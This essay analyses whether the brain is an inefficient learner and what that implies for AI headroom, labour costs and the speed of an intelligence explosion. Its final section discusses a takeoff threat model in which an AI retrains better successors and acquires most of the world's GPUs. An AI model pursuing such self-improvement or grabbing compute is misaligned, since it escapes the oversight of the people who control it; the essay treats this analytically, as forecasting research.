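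The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on to us. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding up to 2 bits, so the genome stores at most 750 megabytes for the whole body. Cannell's higher estimate of the brain's storage is 125 terabytes, more than 160,000 times as much. Even Llama's weights take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each connection in the brain the way training sets each weight in a model.

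The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019, but he still thought much of animal behaviour is innate. Genes can encode rules for wiring a brain, and a single rule can apply to billions of connections. A foal can stand within hours of birth, too soon to have learned this by practice alone. So the genome is too small to hold a large store of facts, but it has plenty of room for a good learning procedure and some built-in expectations about the world.

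Recent skills such as reading and programming help separate inherited knowledge from an inherited ability to learn. They are too new for natural selection to have built them into the brain, yet people learn them from far less text than language models use. Evolution must therefore have contributed mostly a good way of learning, along with older abilities such as vision and speech. Its role is similar to that of the researchers who design a model's architecture and training method, and nobody counts their work as training data. The most successful BabyLM entries also came from better architectures and training methods, although more entrants tried changing the order of the training text.

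ARC-AGI-3 partly controls for inherited knowledge, because its designers tried to ensure that players need to know only a few basics, such as that objects hold together as they move and that some things pursue goals. People know these basics from evolution or early childhood, and models can learn them in training.

The objection is a good one about how much work it takes to create a capable learner from nothing, but it is weaker about how efficiently the brain learns once it exists. That efficiency is what matters for whether a designed system could do better.

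### One model, many users

Developers can copy a trained model to serve millions of people. Divided among a million users, Llama's 36 lifetimes of computation come to about nine and a half hours of brain time each. Copying is a large economic advantage, but it doesn't make the learning itself more efficient, so it doesn't change the comparison with a single person.

Models also cover far more subjects than any one person knows. If Llama's 11 trillion words were spread evenly over 1,000 specialities, each would get 11 billion, about Cannell's figure for a lifetime. But this division overstates the model's efficiency, because the specialities share ordinary language, everyday facts and much else that the model has to learn only once.

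BabyLM largely controls for breadth of knowledge. Nobody expects its models to know law or medicine, but they still understand less than people do after a similar number of words. So breadth explains part of the gap between Llama and a person, but not why a model learns less than a child from about as many words.

The brain clearly learns language from less data than AI does, and at the central estimates it also needs less training computation. AI matches or beats people mainly on narrower measures, such as the number of labelled photographs or actions in a new game needed to learn. These findings are compatible with the brain-inefficiency premise, which is that designed systems could learn much better than brains, even if today's models don't. We can't infer how close the brain is to the best possible learner from its advantage over today's models.

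## Could a learning system be far more efficient than the human brain?

AI developers could make a great deal of progress just by catching up with the brain. People learn language from far fewer words than AI does, so we know that a better learner than today's AI is possible. Nobody has seen a better general learner than the brain, so any figure for how far AI could surpass it is an estimate.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider a future AI that can do all of an AI company's research. They assume that its developer trains it with 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch expects the largest company to manage by 2030. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, so this AI would have to learn 10,000 times more efficiently to match a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that efficiency would have to improve by 2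 to 6 orders of magnitude to match the brain, and could then improve by another 4 to 10.

Even the gap between AI and the brain is partly a projection, since nobody has built the AI in question. It also depends on treating a FLOP in the finished AI as equal in value to a FLOP in an expert's brain. Cannell thinks the gap is much smaller. He estimates that a GPU would need 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to reproduce a brain's lifetime of training, and he predicted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that human-level AI would take about as much training computation as GPT-4. Llama 3.1 used more than three times his figure for GPT-4 and did not reach human level, so that prediction now looks too optimistic.

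### The brain as proof that better AI is possible

Yudkowsky argued for fast takeoff partly on the grounds that the brain is inefficient. Some recent arguments for it rely on the brain's efficiency instead. In May 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasted the hundreds of megawatts that companies use to train AI with the 20 watts of a human brain. He called the gap one route to rapid gains.

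Comparing watts overstates the gap, because a model trains for months and a person for decades. Training a model for three months at 300 megawatts takes 15 million times the brain's power, but only about 125,000 times the energy a brain uses in 30 years. Some of that difference comes from the chips, since a Rubin site does 3.6 to 7 times less arithmetic per joule than the brain, at the central estimate for the brain. That leaves a factor of about 18,000 to 35,000 for the learning itself, which is still a lot of room for improvement and not far from Davidson and Houlden's figure of 10,000.

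Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues in more detail from the brain's example that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack. He points to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learner that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

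Byrnes expects this algorithm to need about one gaming graphics card to train a human-level AI from scratch, and a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Cannell guesses that GPT-4, for example, took 10^25 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 10^22 FLOP, which spread over 30 years is 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must do much less computation than most estimates say, or the new algorithm must be more efficient than the brain.

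Byrnes also thinks that once this new kind of AI did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. It would have to work its way up to human understanding without copying human text, as AlphaZero worked its way up in Go, and he sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick research. You could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, but it took researchers many years to develop it. The same commenter thought the brain looked much more complex than a language model. Another commenter, on the post's LessWrong copy, cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, AI's remaining disadvantage has less to do with a missing algorithm than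 Byrnes supposes.

Byrnes has a good argument that better learning algorithms exist, but a weaker one that somebody will find them suddenly. People knew from birds that heavy things can fly, but still took thousands of years to build an aeroplane.

An efficient brain therefore supports the case for fast progress until AI learns as efficiently as the brain does. The more efficiently the brain learns, the more room a less efficient AI has to improve, because the brain shows that such efficiency is possible. Suppose a human-level AI took 10,000 times as much computation to train as a brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute (computation multiplied by the gain from better software) has been growing about tenfold a year, so catching up with the brain would be worth about four years of progress at that rate. After that, the brain offers no evidence that anything can learn more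 efficiently still.

Better software alone may not make AI as efficient as the brain, because some of the brain's efficiency comes from how its hardware stores and uses weights. Davidson and Houlden point out that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, whereas an AI that improves only its software is limited to existing chips.

### What could be better about a designed learner?

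Davidson and Houlden give several reasons to expect headroom above the brain. Evolution searches blindly and often keeps a bad design. For example, giraffes have a nerve that runs the length of the neck and back, only to end up close to where it started. People also differ widely in ability, and they spend little of their lives on focused study. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible improvements and estimate how much each would multiply the efficiency of training:

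| Improvement | Gain | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | Scaling law for language models |
| Studying only what is relevant | 3 to 10 times | Hours of focused study in a day |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | Judgment |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times | Judgment |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 times | Rough link between computation and IQ |
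| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Judgment |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Judgment |

The estimate of the largest gain rests on a 2022 DeepMind study of language models, known as the Chinchilla paper. Its rule of thumb is that a model makes the best use of a given amount of training computation when it gets about 20 tokens for every parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a model with 10^14 parameters, one per synapse, that receives one piece of data a second for 30 years, or 10^9 pieces in total. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a model should get two million times as much data. A much smaller network could therefore do equally well with more data and far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch's estimate of chip limits, calculated the reduction in computation as 4.5 orders of magnitude.

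We can check this with the paper's formula for a model's error:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E, A and B are constants. With the brain's figures and the published constants, the term for data is more than a hundred times larger than the term for size, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from a lack of data. The cheapest model with the same error has about 300 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion tokens. It uses roughly 50,000 times less computation than the brain, which agrees well with Besiroglu's figure.

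But a model with 300 million parameters is smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, which nobody thinks was as capable as a person. People do far better than the formula predicts, so the brain evidently doesn't follow it. The saving might still hold if the brain followed a formula of the same form with better constants, but nobody has measured one. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may scale quite differently.

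The model that needs less computation also needs about eight times as much data as the brain, so whether the brain is "undertrained" depends on whether computation or data is scarce. For an animal, data is scarce, because it can't live for thousands of years to get by with fewer synapses. In Cannell's view, a developer can choose to spend roughly the same budget on a brain-sized network that trains for one lifetime or on a network a hundred times smaller that trains for much longer. GPT-4 was of the smaller kind, and Cannell thought it had far more factual knowledge than any person but was worse than a human expert at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

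The figure for relevant study assumes that a machine-learning expert does at most eight hours of focused work a day. A machine could study for 24, a factor of three, and skipping the years the expert spent on subjects like poetry and history could raise that to ten. However, sleep also contributes to learning. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell describes it as a short training run in which the brain replays its experiences. Better material could help too, since a good explanation saves a student a lot of time and an AI could provide examples of superhuman work. Davidson and Houlden offer no calculation for the upper figure of 300.

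They mention three biological constraints on the brain's algorithm. Signals travel slowly through the brain. The brain can't reuse the same weights in different places, whereas transformers (the networks behind most language models) can. And a synapse can only adjust itself using information from nearby, whereas a computer can work out how every weight in a network contributed to an error. Today's AI is free of this last constraint but still needs far more words than a child to learn language. So either these constraints don't limit the brain much, or it has other advantages that more than make up for them.

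Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling a person's lifetime computation would be equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points. A 100-point gain would then take 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the computation. They think combining the best human mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might produce such a gain.

Cannell doubts that there is much to gain. When a commenter asked why software couldn't extend whatever separates Einstein from an average person, he answered that ability levels off at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He attributed part of the variation to harmful mutations, which would mean that the cleverest people are already close to the brain's full potential. Another commenter replied that, according to modern genetic studies, most of the variation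 in IQ comes from the combined effect of many common gene variants, as with height.

If so, we can learn little about the limit from von Neumann. Suppose an ability depends on 1,000 variants, and each person has an even chance of getting the better form of each. Nearly everyone will have between 450 and 550 of the better forms, and the luckiest of 100 billion people will have only about 600, so nobody has seen what a person with all 1,000 could do. The benefits might stop adding up well before 1,000, but we can't tell from past geniuses.

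The remaining two improvements are the most speculative. The genome limits how long the brain's learning algorithm can be, but an AI could write a much longer one or build in knowledge directly. It isn't clear that a longer algorithm would learn better, since the main mechanisms of a language model each take a page or less to describe. Copies of an AI would also coordinate better if they exchanged their internal signals instead of talking. That would make a team of copies more capable, but it wouldn't make any one copy learn more efficiently.

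### Adding up the estimates

Multiplying the lower figures gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden at first put the upper total at 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought used the same range of 4 to 12 in February 2025, when it estimated that better software could add about 13 orders of magnitude in total, including the gains needed to match the brain's efficiency. A commenter then added up the upper figures and got 14. Davidson and Houlden corrected their text but kept 10 as the top of the range in their takeoff simulation, because the higher total seemed extreme and they suspected some double counting.

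As suspected, the three items about data partly count the same gain, because a student who spends more hours on relevant material also gets more data, and good material reduces the amount of data a student needs. The genes that make some people cleverer may also be counted twice, since they may work by improving the learning algorithm, which has its own line in the table.

Even without any overlap, all seven gains are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges at once. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has about a 90% chance of falling between 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude. An upper end of 10 is reasonable if we accept the ranges. The lower end of 4 is less secure than it looks, because it depends on six guesses that a gain is at least a factor of three. If each of those gains were a factor of 1.5 and the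 shortage of data made no difference, the total gain would be a factor of 11, or about one order of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden take an improvement of 10 orders of magnitude to mean that the best possible learner, given the computation in a human lifetime, would be as capable as a brain-like learner given ten billion times as much. It does not mean that someone could train a human-level AI with a ten-billionth of a lifetime's computation, which would be 10^14 FLOP, or about a tenth of a second of the brain's work at the central estimate. Davidson and Houlden expect savings at a fixed level of ability to run out much sooner.

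Epoch found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and found no clear examples of much larger gains. Davidson and Houlden treat this as a reason to doubt their own estimate. But Epoch measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so its result is weak evidence about how much more ability a fixed amount of computation could produce. Hardware is a more encouraging precedent, since the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. However, early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so engineers had many easy improvements to make. They may have fewer once they have matched the brain.

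### Has evolution already found the best kind of learner?

Cannell thinks a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that neural networks have been evolving for half a billion years, that several distant lineages evolved similar general solutions, and that human researchers then rediscovered those solutions in deep learning. He describes them all as approximate Bayesian inference, which means the network updates its expectations as evidence comes in, using shortcuts because the exact calculation would take too long. If separate searches keep arriving at the same solution, a radically better one must be very hard to find.

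Cannell also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of the mind. Yudkowsky drew on a theory from evolutionary psychology in which the brain is a collection of mechanisms that each evolved for a specific task. An engineer could presumably improve a great deal on such a patchwork. Cannell believes that the cortex is a single general learner, and that a human brain is a primate brain with about three times the size and three times as long to learn. He thinks this roughly tenfold increase in training was enough to produce language. He says he predicted the success of larger and larger language models, and he considers it evidence for the same view.

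Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex is a general learner, but expects a much faster takeoff. They disagree mainly about whether deep learning already uses the cortex's algorithm.

The convergence Cannell describes is good evidence that neural networks are a good kind of learner, but weaker evidence about how efficient the best one could be. The lineages all had to build their brains out of cells, and researchers took some of their ideas from the brain, so the searches weren't fully independent. Neural networks also differ a great deal from one another. Byrnes notes that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improve at different rates as developers add computation. The hundredfold gain that Epoch found for GPT-2's level of performance also happened entirely within neural networks.

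Cannell himself says in a footnote that he has found potential for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement. He expects AI to need much of this just to reach powerful general intelligence, so he sees it mostly as a way to catch up with the brain.

Cannell's most specific evidence is that people recognize images in close to the fewest steps possible. One critic objected that this doesn't extend to general reasoning, for which Cannell had no comparable argument. Vision has had hundreds of millions of years to improve, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and evolution may barely have begun to refine it. The number of steps also measures only how quickly a trained brain can see, not how much experience or computation it needed to learn to see.

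Cannell conceded that his argument about software was "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware, though he thought his record of predictions supported it. He also denied that it matters much how recently reasoning arose, because people inherit ways of thinking through culture, which changes much faster than genes do. Another commenter answered that culture can't change the brain's basic architecture or what it finds rewarding. Cannell replied that a brain's initial architecture matters little, because a large, flexible network forms most of its own wiring as it learns.

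That may be true of architecture, but it leaves out rewards. Byrnes lists motivation as one way to improve on people, since an AI could care about ideas and getting things done instead of status and gossip. Such an AI could learn more science than a person in the same time even if its learning algorithm were no better.

Another commenter objected that chimpanzee brains are also the product of a very long search, so by Cannell's reasoning we shouldn't have expected anything like humans. Cannell answered that language was a change that could happen only once. It lets people draw on humanity's accumulated knowledge, while a chimpanzee learns from its own life. He thinks a still larger brain would gain new skills but no comparable new source of knowledge. This account is plausible, but someone who had seen only chimpanzees would have had little reason to expect language, so we should be cautious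 about ruling out another change on that scale.

Cannell also denies that AI will be free of human biases. Developers can copy one neural network by training another on its outputs, which they call distillation. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he argues that training a model on the internet distills human minds in the same way. He says this explains why models, like people, respond to flattery and struggle to multiply large numbers.

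The shared biases are good evidence that models pick up human habits from human text, but not that a learner has to have those habits. If the text is the cause, other training might remove them. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model gets credit for any correct answer, even one a person would not have thought of.

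### What evidence would change the estimates?

The amount of computation used to train the first human-level AI would help decide between Cannell's and Byrnes's views. Cannell says some forms of very fast takeoff become possible if matching the brain needs only the lower end of his range, around 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes's estimate works out at about a hundredth of that. A human-level system trained with 10^22 FLOP would be strong evidence for Byrnes and against Cannell's view that deep learning is close to the best approach. On the other hand, Byrnes says language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would have to give up his claim that they lack the core of intelligence.

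Researchers could test the largest factor in Davidson and Houlden's estimate sooner. They could train very large networks on little data and much smaller ones on more data until their error rates match, then compare how well the two handle unfamiliar problems. If the large networks did much better, the brain's size would look like a good use of computation, and the estimate could fall by up to 5 orders of magnitude. If the small ones did just as well, Cannell would have to explain why the brain's extra synapses are worth having.

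Someone could also test how much AI methods have improved by training the best possible model with only the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, then estimating how much computation the methods of 2020 would have needed to match it. If they would have needed far more than 100 times as much, that would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that 10 orders of magnitude of headroom is too many. It still wouldn't show how much of that headroom lies above the brain. To find that out, we would need AI to match people's efficiency in both data and computation, and then see whether it kept improving.

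## Does efficiency decide what intelligence costs?

The brain-inefficiency premise is about intelligence per dollar, but joules, operations and training words don't convert to dollars at a fixed rate. An employer choosing between a person and an AI compares the cost of finished work, and electricity is only part of that cost.

### Electricity is cheap

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raised this objection in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. He asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as John von Neumann, provided it was smarter and thought a thousand times faster.

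A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That is a sixtieth of the $120 an hour that the testing organization METR uses as the cost of a software engineer. A machine that could do the engineer's job would have to use 60,000 times as much power as a brain for its electricity to cost as much as the engineer.

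Cannell largely accepts this. He says workers cost roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on, which fits the figure of 60,000. He thought a human-level AI could not be viable if it used 10,000 times the brain's energy, but its electricity would cost about $20 an hour, which is too much for low-paid work but not for engineering. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a billionfold gap would make such an AI unviable, since its electricity would cost $2 million an hour, and that a gap of 100 or 1,000 times would not.

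Cannell also estimated the cost of a human-level agent. In 2022 he thought that anyone who knew how the brain learns could train a brain-sized model in about a month for $1 million, then run 1,000 copies of it on 1,000 GPUs. Each copy would use about 1 kilowatt. The table converts his yearly figures to hourly ones, assuming the machines run all the time and the engineer works 2,000 hours a year:

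| | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling for one copy | $2,000 | $0.23 |
| Cheap rented GPU, power included | $5,000 | $0.57 |
| Business-grade rented GPU | $20,000 | $2.28 |
| All 1,000 business-grade GPUs, if only one copy has work | $20 million | $2,280 |
| Software engineer | $240,000 | $120 |

Cannell concluded that such agents would have little or no price advantage in low-paid physical work and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming and research. That may be too cautious, because a machine can work more than four times as many hours a year as an employee. At $2.28 an hour, the machine would cost about a fiftieth as much as the engineer.

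The fourth row matters more than the first, because a brain-sized model needs so much memory that running one copy costs almost as much as running a thousand. The same is true of newer chips. At an assumed $10 an hour each, the 35 Rubin GPUs needed for a 10-terabyte model would rent for $350 an hour, including less than $9 for electricity. One copy would cost nearly three times as much as the engineer. The chips can do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies at the central estimate for the brain, which would reduce the cost to 35 cents an hour each. If customers used the copies only half the time, each hour of use would cost 70 cents.

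Cannell replied to Kokotajlo that energy will become a larger share of the cost. As chip progress slows, chips will keep their value for longer, reducing depreciation, which makes up most of the rental price today. He is probably right, but the total cost could still fall. Suppose everything except power in the $20,000 a year became ten times cheaper. The bill would fall to $3,800, and power's share of it would rise from a tenth to just over half. Halving the energy use would then save 26% instead of 5%, so energy efficiency would matter more, but AI would already be much cheaper.

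He has a stronger argument about very large numbers of machines. The world's entire power supply, which he puts at less than 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million agents using 20 kilowatts each. But he agrees that the supply of GPUs is a much tighter limit. If human-level AI arrived suddenly, he expects buyers would bid up the price of GPUs until most of the saving over human workers disappeared, and this would last until factories caught up. For a while, then, the price of AI work could depend more on wages than on the cost of running the machines.

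Estimates for today's language models also suggest that energy is a minor cost. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate from Epoch AI of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token. A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 1 to 20 cents. A person speaking at two and a half words a second would need 83 hours to say as much, and their brain would use 1.7 kilowatt-hours. So a language model uses between about a seventeenth and 1.2 times as much energy per word as a talking person's brain. At the engineer's rate, the person's 83 hours would cost $10,000.

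Electricity doesn't explain much of the difference in price between models, either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found posted prices from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens, a 15,000-fold range, whereas the energy estimates for output tokens vary by a factor of 20.

### Birds and aircraft

Vaniver, who compared birds with jets in a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, also pointed out that calories from petroleum are so cheap that a plane can cost less to run even though it burns more of them. He suggested that much of AI's value may come from a similar switch to a resource that is easier to get.

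Kokotajlo had developed the comparison in more detail in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He imagined a sceptic in the late 1800s listing everything that birds could do and machines couldn't, such as soaring for hours without flapping or steering without crashing. The list would have been accurate, but the sceptic would have been wrong to doubt powered flight. Kokotajlo thought engineers mainly lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. He had an assistant collect figures for old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for weight. The planes that followed were far less energy-efficient than birds.

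He argued that evolution makes animals efficient whether or not the job requires it. Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain were enough for human-level AI, evolution would still have favoured our smaller, more intricate brain, because food and birth limit brain size. The brain's efficiency is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI has to be efficient.

I think this part of the argument succeeds, but the history of flight supports it only weakly.

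Kokotajlo called it weak evidence and wanted a wider study of inventions that have a natural counterpart. His engine data were incomplete, and he picked out power-to-weight ratio as the key variable more than a century after the Wright brothers' first flight. For AI, he assumed the key variables were network size and training length, but he didn't argue for that choice.

The comparison also fails on price. Airlines never had to compete with birds, because birds don't carry passengers, but most AI has to be cheaper or better than the people who already do the same work. It is also obvious when a plane fails to fly, while checking whether an AI's work is any good may require paying someone.

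### The same task, done by AI and by people

METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used one of METR's charts to work out what the agents cost. Ord, a philosopher, divided the cost of an attempt by the number of hours the task would take a person, which gives an hourly rate to set against the engineer's $120:

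| | Lower rate | Rate near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 to attempt a 45-minute task that an engineer would do for $90. On a 2-hour task, it costs as much as the engineer, $240, and still fails half the time. Its hourly rate rises on longer tasks because each extra dollar of computation adds less to what the model can do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same levelling off when models reason for longer.

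Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as models took on longer tasks, and that practical use would therefore lag behind METR's headline trend. He called the evidence moderate. It covers only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and METR had to estimate the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their true costs may be several times lower than estimated.

A second comparison comes from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC puzzle tests. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 93% at $1.88. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly less accurate than they were, but it is cheaper than paying a person $20 an hour if a puzzle takes that person six minutes or more.

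On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 contest cost $0.20 a task, which the person earns in 36 seconds. But it solved only 24% of the tasks, and each task had been solved by at least two untrained people.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn efficiently and still be expensive to run. In one run, it took about half as many actions as people did, but the run cost $18,817, according to R&D World. That would pay a person $20 an hour for about 940 hours, almost certainly far longer than the games take. The run with the standard harness cost more, $26,098, and scored much lower. ARC Prize accordingly treats efficiency in actions and in computing resources as separate measures.

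### How fast are prices falling?

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% a year to tenfold a year, mainly because researchers hold different things constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, about fourfold a year. But a median can fall just because more companies start selling small models.

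In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the price of reaching a given test score by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged per token. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The evidence is much thinner for some tests than for others, with 138 prices for a set of difficult science questions but only 21 for a test of software repairs.

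Zhu, in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), compared ways of adjusting prices for quality, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. A price index usually follows the price of each product over time. Suppose a company releases three models in turn, each twice as capable as the last and sold at the same price. An index that follows each model separately records no change, although customers now get four times as much capability for their money. Between January 2025 and July 2026, an index of this kind fell by about 7% a year. Zhu found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell about seven times as fast, or roughly 39% a year.

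| What stays constant | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Falls 7% | *The Price of Intelligence* |
| Capability, priced per token | Falls about 39% | *The Price of Intelligence* |
| Nothing (median posted price) | Falls about fourfold | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| The score on a test | Falls 5- to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Being the most capable model | Rises 3- to 18-fold | *The Price of Progress* |

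The last two rows are compatible, because a new ability is expensive when it first appears and gets cheaper as smaller models acquire it. If agents followed the trend for test scores, GPT-5's $240 attempt at a 2-hour task would cost $24 to $48 a year later. That would considerably weaken Ord's worry about cost, because a new ability might become affordable after only a year or so.

The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task takes, so Zhu treats the price of a completed task as a separate question. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, the median answer that earned full credit cost $0.052 from models released before 2026 and $0.039 from those released since July 2026. The median fell only because cheaper models began to answer correctly. For any one question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because the length of answers grew faster than the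 price of tokens fell.

Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Even the low end is slightly faster than the recent 1.4-fold yearly gain in AI chips' energy efficiency.

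### Failures and checking

Benchmarks usually come with an answer key, so checking an answer costs almost nothing, but at work someone often has to check it by hand. On the 45-minute task, GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success and each attempt costs $10. If automatic tests can spot a failure, and each new attempt has the same chance, a success costs $20 on average, compared with $90 for the engineer. But if an engineer has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, each one costs $30 more and the average cost of a success rises to $80, which removes nearly all of the saving. The cost could be higher in practice, because a model that fails once may well fail the same way again.

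Long tasks make failure more expensive. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation from early 2026, builds on Ord's suggestion that agents have a half-life, meaning that the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. In the simplest version, an agent costs c dollars per hour of task, a person costs w, the task takes t hours and the half-life is h hours. Then

cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h) for the agent, and w × t for the person.

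The agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than h × log2(w/c), where h is the agent's half-life, w is the person's rate and c is the agent's rate. If the agent's rate is a hundredth of the person's and its half-life is one hour, the limit is 6.6 hours. Cutting its rate another tenfold raises the limit to 10 hours, while doubling its half-life raises it to 13.3 hours. In this model, better reliability can extend the range of tasks on which the agent is cheaper by more than a large price cut does.

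In the model, the agent has to start from the beginning after every failure, so it would complete a 10-hour task once in 1,024 attempts on average. If someone could divide the task into ten 1-hour pieces and check each one, the agent would need about 20 hours on average instead of more than 10,000. This is often possible in software, where programmers can test each part as they go, but usually not in business strategy, where it takes months to find out whether the first step was right.

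*Agent economics* also claims that longer half-lives require a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job. That seems too pessimistic because, as Ord notes, the time horizons METR measures grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours by 2025 without such a breakthrough.

### Which kinds of efficiency lower the cost?

Energy per operation has a small effect on the cost of AI in a data centre today. It matters much more for a robot that has to carry its own power supply, as Cannell points out. Memory has a larger effect on cost, since a company that can't share a brain-sized model among many users may pay a thousand times as much for each copy. Algorithms that reach the same answer with less computation lower the cost directly.

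Learning efficiency matters less for work that a model can already do, because the developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users. It matters more where experience is expensive. Kokotajlo sketched an argument that an AI that learned slowly from experience would make many costly mistakes while learning to run a company, and that its skills might be out of date by the time it had them. He wasn't convinced, partly because he thought someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that planes needed the energy efficiency of birds.

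AI is already much cheaper than people for short pieces of work that are easy to check. Current models can reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions in *Razavi-Bench* for about a cent each, the price of a third of a second of the engineer's time. Harder questions cost far more. A score of about 88% on the test's 150 answers costs less than $3, and 95% costs about $8. Raising the score by the last 3.5 points, or about five more correct answers, costs another $20, roughly $4 per answer. Even $4 is only two minutes of the engineer's pay, so on questions like these AI is cheaper almost whenever it can give a right answer that someone can quickly recognize. The case for AI being cheaper is much weaker for work that takes many hours and has steps that are expensive to check, because a lower price per token does little to offset the cost of failures.

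## How much does fast takeoff depend on the brain being inefficient?

A fast takeoff requires AI to produce better AI repeatedly in a short time, and cheap AI labour alone isn't enough to make that happen. Cannell thinks it is very unlikely to happen within days, mainly because each new model has to be trained and the world has a limited number of chips.

### Cannell's limit on takeoff within days

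In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better network or learning method. The old model's weights don't fit the new design, so the AI has to train a new model from scratch. How long this takes depends on how much computation the training needs and how many chips the AI controls.

For the computation, he used his estimate of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for a human-level AI. He estimated from NVIDIA's revenue and a price of about $27,000 per chip that the company sold a few hundred thousand top GPUs a year. GPUs lose most of their value within a few years, so he put the world's total at less than a million. A million GPUs at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 10^26 FLOP a day.

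He assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times as much computation as the last, although the gap between successive GPT models looked more like a hundredfold. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, the next level takes 10^27, which would occupy all million GPUs for 12 days. If human level takes only 10^24, the AI could train the next two levels in 31 hours, but the third would take another 12 days.

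Cannell gave takeoff within a week a low probability because it needs all of these at once:

- The AI gets hold of a very large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day. He guessed that only a tenth were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost over $20 million a day.
- Its design is far ahead of what other teams have.
- Training works about as well across data centres all over the world as it does in one place.
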